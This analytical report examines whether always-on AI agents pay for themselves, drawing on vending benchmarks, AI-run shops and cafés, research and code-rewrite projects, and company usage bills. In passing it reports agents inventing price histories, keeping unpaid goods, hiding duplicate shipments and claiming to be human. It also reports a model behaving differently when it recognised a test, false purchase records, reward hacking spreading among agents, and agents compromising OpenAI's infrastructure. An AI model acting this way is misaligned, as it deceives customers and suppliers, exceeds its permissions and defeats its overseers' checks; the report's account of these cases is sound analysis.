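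GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench ranking in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the $11,182 made by its predecessor, Opus 5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best result. An agent that computed without pause at $3 an hour would spend $26,280 in a year, more than any model has made.

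Some of the profit may also depend on deceiving suppliers, who in a real business could sue or stop delivering. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

A low score can also mislead, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in a real shop. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable public models, came only 12th in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices.

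Like AutoVend, Vending-Bench 2 covers profit and persistence, but it runs for twice as long and involves more bargaining. It is still limited to the work of running one small business.

### Project Vend and the shops that followed

Andon Labs also runs real shops. The first was Project Vend, a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 choose the stock, set the prices and try to avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic reports that the model lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes and other goods far below cost. At one point the model claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

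For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used a newer model and added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive to set targets and approve plans. The Decoder reports that the store became profitable and that weeks with negative margins largely ended. This is the best profit result in any of the real trials, but conditions were very favourable, since the customers were Anthropic's own staff and Andon Labs handled deliveries. A positive margin also means only that goods sold for more than they cost, which does not necessarily cover the cost of tokens or restocking labour.

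A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did much worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that the newspaper's reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, nevertheless thinks the problem is solved for vending machines. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) quotes him as doubting that humans could do much better. Andon Labs has since opened its platform for AI-run businesses to others, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

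Shops with rent and staff have been much harder for agents to run. At Andon Market in San Francisco, a Claude-based agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

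Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and that the store had lost about $13,000 by the time of the article. Luna calculated that the store would need to make about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, it looks too low, because rent alone is about $250 a day and two full-time workers would add about $340 at an illustrative $30 an hour, before the cost of stock. Slashdot's summary of a newspaper's visit in September describes a shop with no customers that was still losing money.

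In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café since mid-April 2026. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Lichtenberg reports that the café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. This is good evidence of breadth, since nobody built Mona specifically for permits or job interviews. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on set-up costs.

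The Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona was still unprofitable seven months after it opened. Tuutti reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. If a purchase averages $7, nine purchases bring in $63. An agent that costs $3 an hour would use that up in 21 hours, leaving nothing for coffee, wages or rent.

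Nobody ran a similar shop in the same place with a human in charge, so neither shop shows that the agent is a worse manager than a person would be. Many new cafés lose money, and Andon Labs may have chosen poor locations. Mona's case shows that an agent can stay deployed for months without covering its costs, because the experiment is worth the money to Andon Labs.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

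On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published a trial of businesses without rent or shop staff. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, debit card, payment service, browser and email. The agents had to invent something to sell that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours.

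| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 excluding computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too literally.

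Claude Fable 5.2, which had been very cautious in the simulation, was the only model that sold steadily. Its main products were energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. It converted 1.7% of ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640. Its five businesses spent about $1,710, so they would still have lost a little money even if fulfilling the extra sales had cost nothing.

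This trial tests profit and breadth, because each agent had to find a market, build a product and advertise it. It hardly tests persistence, because three days is too short to judge a business that pays for advertising before it has regular customers. Ranking agents by profit over such a short period also favours those that don't try to build a business.

### What an agent needs to pay its own costs

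An agent that covered all its own costs would be the clearest case of economic viability. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, work out what this takes. They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent controls its own money and earns enough to keep going. It can copy itself to other computers at the third level, so that no single company can shut it down, and at the fourth it can also revise its own code and strategies. Viability requires only the second level, which an agent reaches when

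expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

Each term covers the same period, such as a week. A shop also has to pay for rent, stock and wages. Andon Labs' 15 online businesses did not meet the condition, since they spent over $4 for every dollar of sales, not counting inference.

Qu and colleagues argue that self-funding agents are a near-term possibility because an agent can already hold cryptocurrency without an identity document and use it to pay for inference and servers. They admit that evidence on earnings is thin. In one of their examples, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also cite an hourly cost of about $1 for a cheap model. An agent that ran all week at that price and earned $200 would have $32 left for its other costs, but at $3 an hour it would lose $304.

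They also cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, as a sign that agents can't yet earn a living. That figure is out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. At that rate, a freelance agent would still have to pay for about 2.4 attempts per accepted project, and it would need clients who tolerate the failures.

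An agent that covers its costs overall may still not be worth running all week, because profits in some hours can offset losses in others.

### Ten weeks of research

The longest well-documented trial of a single agent comes from a university. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, asked a general-purpose model to improve the design of an image-recognition network under an unusual constraint, so the standard recipes didn't apply. The agent chose each change, wrote the code, started the training run, and read and logged the result. It built on the changes that helped and undid the others. In ten weeks it tested about a hundred ideas, using roughly 150 training jobs and 2,400 hours of GPU time.

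The agent was active for about 10% of the ten weeks, or 168 of 1,680 hours, which is equivalent to one week of continuous work. The rest of the time was spent waiting in the queue for the shared computers or on training. The agent ended its turn after submitting each job, and a small script restarted it when the job finished, so it used no tokens while it waited.

An agent that worked twice as fast would have shortened the programme only from ten weeks to nine and a half, and the duty cycle would have fallen to about 5%. To keep one agent busy, an owner would need about ten such projects at once and enough hardware for all of them. Safdar and Saadeldin deliberately ran one experiment at a time so they could tell which change had caused which result.

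People also spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and unblocking the agent while the work was active. If they did this every day, they spent 70 to 140 hours in total, or 25 to 50 minutes for each hour of agent activity. At $100 an hour, 70 hours would cost $7,000. Safdar and Saadeldin put token use at tens of millions, and 50 million tokens at $5 per million would cost $250. Renting the graphics processors at an illustrative $2 an hour would add $4,800. The tokens would then make up about 2% of the total cost, so their price would have had almost no effect on whether the project was worth running.

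The value of the agent's work also fell sharply over time. Its first successful idea produced 80% of the total improvement on the first dataset. In the first phase, four of its first six ideas and five of the next seven improved the design, but only six of the following 29 did, and those gains were tiny. In the last phase, only two of 18 ideas helped. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, but then proposed another small variation.

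The agent got past its first plateau only after people gave it access to research papers and let it change more of the code. The share of ideas that involved new code then rose from 5% to 76%. Several things changed at the same time, so access to the papers may not be the only cause. People also decided when to move to harder datasets, suggested five directions for the last phase, and ended the project. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to their own rule of keeping only immediate improvements, which rewards small, safe steps.

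The case is a good test of persistence and a partial test of breadth, since the agent did every part of one kind of research. It doesn't test profitability, because nobody put a price on the result. It was a single run, and no human researcher worked on the same problem for comparison.

### Rewriting large programs

Software rewrites have produced more impressive results in less time. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising throughout.

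*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with support from a team, and reported an AI bill of about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

The AI bill averages about $47 an hour around the clock over those months, enough to run 15 agents continuously at $3 an hour each. Five engineers at $100 an hour would cost about $1 million in a year. The AI bill plus three and a half months of one engineer's time comes to about $180,000, or 18% of that. Including the supporting team's hours would raise the $180,000 total, as would any long-term cost of maintaining code that people didn't write.

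By their leaders' estimates, both projects show that agents can be worth their cost on work that lasts for weeks. The projects test persistence and cost savings rather than profit, and they are weak tests of breadth. Rewriting a program also suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and an engineer can compare the two automatically. The need for agents then falls once the new version is finished.

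### Errors that build up unattended

Many of the failures in these trials are small mistakes that nobody corrected. One cause is forgetting. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Landymore quotes an Andon Labs employee who suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had lost track of its own lateness policy while an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

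Luna recommended dismissal only after several warnings, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) connects the episode to agents' more general difficulty in acting without a direct prompt. This difficulty counts against Shipper's expectation that an agent people never turn off will be proactive.

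False records can do more harm than missing ones, because the agent later relies on them. When about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to an Andon Labs purchasing agent, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. So long operation may be harder with many small, overlapping jobs than with one large job that lasts weeks.

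Accurate records don't always help either. In one AutoVend run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about five weeks, although some of the products weren't selling. The warehouse held 2,158 units of one such product when the agent ordered another 80. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to load 16 units of a product when only three were left, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned 5 yuan of gross profit since the previous day's visit. At that rate, daily visits to the machine would lose about 5,400 yuan over 180 days.

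In the research project, simple record-keeping reduced these problems. Safdar and Saadeldin required the agent to reread its log at the start of each session and also to write a summary when the log grew too long. Removing the fixed template for log entries made the agent's decisions noticeably worse. They also had to fix several failures by hand or with small programs. For example, the agent mistook queued jobs for running ones and twice tried to train a network on a computer where this was forbidden.

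Errors can also spread from one agent to another. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) covers 17 experiments on this with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing the work. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

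The experiments matter for persistence when an owner runs many agents together, though they don't test profit or breadth. If ten agents each cheat 2% of the time and never see one another's work, a round of ten jobs contains 0.2 cheats on average. If they all see each other's work and one of them cheats, a rate of 44% among the other nine would add about four more. It is therefore not enough for a reviewer to reject the first bad result, because the other agents may already have copied the method. The owner also needs to keep the agents' records separate, or remove the cheat from any shared record before the next job starts.

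## Usage records and bills from heavy users of agents

Organisations that use agents for their own work decide every day whether to leave them running. Their usage records and bills are therefore closer to Shipper's test than any trial is, but they show only that someone kept an agent running, possibly for reasons other than saving or making money.

### OpenAI's researchers

The most detailed record comes from OpenAI, which also sells agents. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers the staff of its research organisation. In mid-August, agents there ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. At the per-token API prices that outside developers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

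Converted to hours, the ratio is

3.1 × 8 = 24.8 agent-hours per human workday

This equals one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. Over five working days, this totals 124 hours, or 74% of the hours in a week.

The total of 24.8 agent-hours could fit into a normal working day, without any agent running overnight. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the total includes parallel agents and the subagents they start. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, the typical researcher ran four agents at once, and four agents produce 24.8 agent-hours in 6.2 hours.

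The heaviest users depend even more on parallel agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, users at the company's 99th percentile regularly used more than 60 agent-hours a day. That takes an average of 2.5 agents running around the clock, or six running for ten hours.

People also had to step in often. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one intervention. If the share were exactly half and tasks were independent, an agent that succeeded at four such tasks in a row, about 24 hours of human work, would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing so without help. The chance of completing any four such tasks without help would be lower, because some tasks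 fail.

OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the figures cover more than scientists. The figures also miss some agent use because staff keep changing their tools.

### Why the median bill gives no hourly cost

The $600 is the median user's bill, whereas the 24.8 hours are an average that includes the heaviest users, so dividing one by the other, which gives $24 an hour, does not give the cost of an agent-hour.

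Suppose three researchers run agents for 2, 10 and 62.4 hours a day, at $60 an hour. Their daily bills are $120, $600 and $3,744. The median bill is $600 and the average running time is 24.8 hours, the same as at OpenAI. Dividing the median bill by the average running time gives about $24 an hour, although each researcher paid $60.

The two published bills imply a minimum for the average. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average is at least $940, even if everyone else spends nothing. The true average is probably much higher. If bills follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits incomes and spending, the average would be about $3,770.

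| Assumption about the average daily bill | Average bill | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the median (invalid) | $600 | $24 |
| Lowest value that fits both published bills | $940 | $38 |
| Lognormal distribution | $3,770 | $152 |

Even the $38 is valid only if the bills and the running time cover the same people and the same days.

These figures also rely on published API rates, which, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out, don't disclose what OpenAI pays internally. If OpenAI has idle chips, another agent-hour costs it little more than the electricity, and $7,000 a day overstates the expense. If customers are waiting for capacity, each token that a researcher uses is one that OpenAI can't sell, and the API price is a fair estimate of the lost revenue.

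### Running time and useful work

Running time measures activity rather than output. Three hours spent repeating a failed step add as much to the total as three hours spent fixing a bug. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.55 with no loss of output.

Spending can also rise without a matching rise in output. Tunguz puts the median researcher's bill at $14 a day in late March. The programmer Simon Willison says OpenAI's chart stays flat at around $150 from June into July, then climbs to about $600 in August. The median researcher's output is unlikely to have quadrupled in a few weeks, but switching to a more expensive model or giving each job to several subagents could raise the bill that quickly.

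Benchmark costs also suggest that much of the spending doesn't turn into finished work. At the 3% cost ratio from METR's benchmark runs, $600 a day would buy work that would take a $100-an-hour engineer about 200 hours, or 25 workdays. Nothing in OpenAI's records suggests a gain of that size. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, newer models may cost more, and many agent-hours presumably go to work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

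Some of OpenAI's other records come closer to measuring output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the available computing power had also grown. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. The drop in requests is better evidence than running time because it reflects work that colleagues no longer have to do, but it covers only troubleshooting. High-level planning is still a tiny share of the agents' output tokens, so people continue to decide what to research.

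OpenAI has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the ratio. It repeats the 3.1 figure in a post arguing that more capable models make more work worth paying for.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents do useful research, a laboratory's models should improve faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

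METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the factor is only 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

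Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the details could speed up other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been especially useful here, because bottlenecks determine whether another agent-hour adds anything.

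Anthropic was less certain about its speed-up in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, but it called a speed-up above two plausible. It still thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

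Code output at Anthropic has grown far more than the pace of research. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimates from this that coding agents alone have at least doubled a researcher's output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Making coding eight times faster can make a whole project only about twice as fast. Suppose coding takes 60 hours of a 100-hour project and agents make it eight times faster. The project now takes 40 + 7.5 = 47.5 hours, a speed-up of 2.1. Even instant coding would raise this only to 2.5. Further coding by agents therefore adds very little unless they also take over some of the other 40 hours. They may be starting to do so, since Anthropic counts Claude as leading 26% of its research and development (Campbell,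 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

A doubled pace of research could easily be worth an enormous token bill to a company racing its rivals. But that would justify running the agents on average, not necessarily during their least valuable hours.

### How long other users let agents run

Staff at AI laboratories have early access to models and rarely pay for their own tokens. Data on the laboratories' customers show much shorter runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. It measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

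The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. An agent would need 13,440 median turns to fill a week, and it would have to wait for the user after each one.

People supervise these agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for trouble and stepping in, which they can't do while asleep. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came because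 the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

As the product improved between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At that rate, however, someone still has to be available to step in.

Anthropic thinks its models could handle more independence than users give them, partly because the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. If so, turn lengths understate what agents can do. But users may have good reasons for caution, since they have to deal with the agents' mistakes.

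All these run lengths come from interactive sessions, where a person is present by design. Always-on agents mostly reach Anthropic's models through the API, where the company can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so it could only examine individual tool calls. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Regular checks that computer systems were still working were among the groups of calls with the highest average autonomy, scoring 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. An agent doing these checks may well run all year, but its job is closer to simple monitoring than to research.

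Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or 12% of the week. This suggests that people use it for much of their working time and then close it.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found even tighter limits in other industries. The study interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in use or in pilot projects, in fields such as finance, technology and corporate services. Among agents with available data, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Most developers (74%) used human review to check the results.

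Reliability was the developers' main problem, and they dealt with it by restricting what the agents could do, including how many steps they could take. Sixteen of the 20 teams defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, for instance, helps clinicians obtain insurance approval by always looking up the coverage first, then reviewing medical necessity, and then identifying risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sealed test environment.

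A step limit also limits the duty cycle. Suppose an agent takes ten one-minute steps and then waits an average of 20 minutes for someone to respond. It runs for a third of the 40-hour working week, or 13.3 hours, which is a duty cycle of 8% over the full week. At night, when nobody responds, it stops after ten minutes. Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches, but those agents stop when the requests run out.

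Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Their sample also over-represents their own professional networks and teams with a working product. They present the percentages as evidence of how developers work, not as estimates for all agents. Still, these agents seem to have been economically viable even though they did not run for long. Of the developers who had compared their agent with other software or with human work, 83% preferred the agent. The teams they interviewed said that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and senior engineers who would otherwise do the work.

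### Bills larger than the payroll

By the spring of 2026, running costs were no longer negligible for some heavy users. In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, says of his deep learning team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'* notes that he doesn't specify whether he means the total or the cost per worker. Both comparisons give the same answer for a single team, so what the computing was used for matters more.

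A deep learning team needs a lot of computing to train models, even if nobody on the team uses an agent. Suppose one spends $1 million a year on staff and $3 million on computing, of which $2.8 million goes to training. It spends three times as much on computing as on staff, but at most $200,000, a fifth of its staff spending, on agents.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking computing's share of all research spending as a sign of automation. For the team above, the share is $3 million out of $4 million, or 75%. They caution that the share can also rise because of larger training runs, higher prices or wasteful use, so they recommend combining it with a breakdown of what the computing is for, including how much goes to agents inside the company. Catanzaro's remark includes no such breakdown, so it is weak evidence about agents.

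Uber is a clearer case because its bill was for coding tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for them in four months, three times the planned rate. To encourage adoption, the company had ranked teams by total use on an internal leaderboard. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said that without a direct link between the spending and useful features for customers, "that trade becomes harder to justify".

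A company can overspend its budget for these tools without losing money on them. The budget may have been too low, and if an engineer saves ten hours a week at $100 an hour, the savings cover a bill of about $4,000 a month. Macdonald complained that nobody could show the benefit. The developers in Pan and colleagues' study often had the same problem, since only 39% had compared their agents with existing software or human work.

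Uber responded by capping each employee's spending on agentic coding tools at $1,500 a month per tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

The cap is generous for someone who uses an agent during the working day, but it is too low to run one continuously at ordinary prices. An agent that costs $3 an hour would use up $1,500 in 500 hours, and a month has about 730. OpenAI's median researcher would reach the limit in two and a half days. The cap also ignores the value of the work, so an engineer with a profitable backlog has to stop at $1,500, while a colleague can spend $1,400 on work that nobody needs. Uber's limit is therefore better evidence that the company couldn't tell which hours of agent use were valuable than that the extra hours were worthless.

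### Subsidies, targets and tokenmaxxing

The person who decides whether to leave an agent on often doesn't pay for each extra hour it runs. The agent may then run all week even though its least valuable hours cost more than they are worth.

Flat-rate subscriptions had this effect until providers restricted them. The example agent from the theory of continuous running costs $3 an hour in tokens and does work worth only $1 an hour outside office hours. On a flat fee, and within the plan's limits, its owner gains $128 a week by leaving it on for the 128 hours outside office hours. The provider supplies $384 worth of tokens at list price for those hours and receives no extra payment. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped allowing third-party agents to run on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. An owner who pays for each token would be better off turning the same agent off outside office hours, even though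 its capability and the value of its work have not changed.

A provider may not lose money on a flat fee, because its costs are lower than its list prices and its other subscribers may use very little. It may also accept losses on heavy users for a while to win customers. But in either case, the number of hours an agent runs reflects the pricing plan more than the agent.

Employees with free access to their company's tokens are in the same position as flat-rate subscribers. A usage target also rewards them for each extra token. Engineers call running up token use for its own sake "tokenmaxxing". If two teams finish identical migrations, one for $2,000 and the other for $10,000, the wasteful team would rank higher on a leaderboard like Uber's. An engineer who uses regular summaries and fresh records to cut an agent's token use by nine tenths would drop in the ranking despite saving the company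 money.

Status can have the same effect without any formal target. Axios reports that Amos Bar-Joseph, chief executive of the start-up Swan AI, boasted on LinkedIn about the company's Anthropic bill and presented it as a sign of "the first autonomous business". A large bill may impress investors or recruits, and for a small company that publicity could be worth the money even if the agents' work did not pay for itself.

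Very heavy use is harder to interpret than moderate use. OpenAI's researchers work at a company that sells tokens, probably don't pay for their own, and can compare their usage with their colleagues'. Some of the $7,000 bills may pay for excellent research and others for agents that nobody remembered to stop, and the total doesn't show which. A company could find out by charging agent use to each team's general budget, so that a team has to give up something else to keep an agent running overnight.

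### Caps and shutdowns as a test of irreversibility

Shipper argues that once people run their agents day and night, they won't go back to running them less. The caps and cancellations of 2026 are an early test of this claim, although few of the users involved had been running agents continuously.

Uber limited its spending but kept the tools. Fortune also cites a report that Microsoft began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, a rival tool from its own subsidiary. Neither company went back to writing software without agents, which supports Shipper's view that nobody can uninvent the technology. But a company can quickly replace a particular agent, or run its agents for fewer hours. If the threshold depends on those hours, a company that has crossed it can later fall back below it.

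OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that on 20 July the company temporarily shut down the service that runs isolated computing environments for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company could therefore stop important AI workloads for safety reasons, even though it had strong reasons to hurry.

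On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total before the restriction, and that the total then fell by about 2%. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2 and other models gained about 50. That gain was 17.2% for the other models, so they started with roughly 293 units. The total fell from 393 units to 384.

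Total computing was thus much harder to reduce than the use of any one model. This probably depends on who owns the capacity. OpenAI has presumably committed to paying for its chips whether it uses them or not, so it saves little by leaving them idle. Uber pays by the token, so it saves money whenever it uses fewer tokens. If economic reasons ever make agents impossible to turn off, this should happen first at companies that have already paid for the hardware.

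However, the restrictions applied to training, not to the coding agents that researchers use every day. Spending on those agents rose steeply from late July, during the same weeks. The agents that had compromised the infrastructure may have been different ones, but the timing still weakens the inference that continuous use shows trust. Shipper assumes that people leave an agent on only if they expect it to do no harm while they are away. But OpenAI's staff used agents more heavily than ever just after a serious security failure, while the company added monitoring and stricter controls.

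## Employers' reports, surveys and employment figures

A company with a large token bill is willing to pay for agents, but it may still employ everyone it did before. Customer service is the best place to check whether agents have replaced human labour, because round-the-clock agents are most common there and companies have published figures on them since 2024.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a support assistant based on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* gives Klarna's results for the first month. The assistant, available day and night in 23 markets, held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries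 fell by 25%, and that customers got their answer in under two minutes instead of 11.

At two minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 77,000 hours, so on average about 105 were open at any moment of the month. The service therefore ran almost continuously, but each conversation was short and many were simple. According to CX Dive, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gives "did I pay Klarna?" as an example of a customer's question.

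Klarna's estimate of the labour it saves has risen since then. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) gives an estimate of 853 employees for November 2025, along with savings of $60 million. If that is one year's saving, it comes to about $70,000 per employee. But the estimate depends heavily on how Klarna converts conversations into a number of employees. OODA Loop quotes Siemiatkowski as saying in 2025 that the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people. That is roughly 1,600 errands per person each month, whereas the 2024 figures imply 3,300 conversations. Either the later errands took longer or Klarna changed how it counts.

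None of these 700 to 853 people were on Klarna's payroll, because outside companies employed its support agents. Siemiatkowski says these agents moved on to other clients and "nobody lost their job", but Klarna is not well placed to know what happened to another company's staff. The Irish Examiner's *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs* had earlier reported that Klarna itself spoke of cutting hundreds of jobs as it introduced AI.

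In May 2025, PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna still used "a few thousand" human agents through contractors. The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats, but these were the simple questions, and people handled the long cases. If there were 2,000 human agents, the assistant, which did the work of 700, accounted for about a quarter of all support labour.

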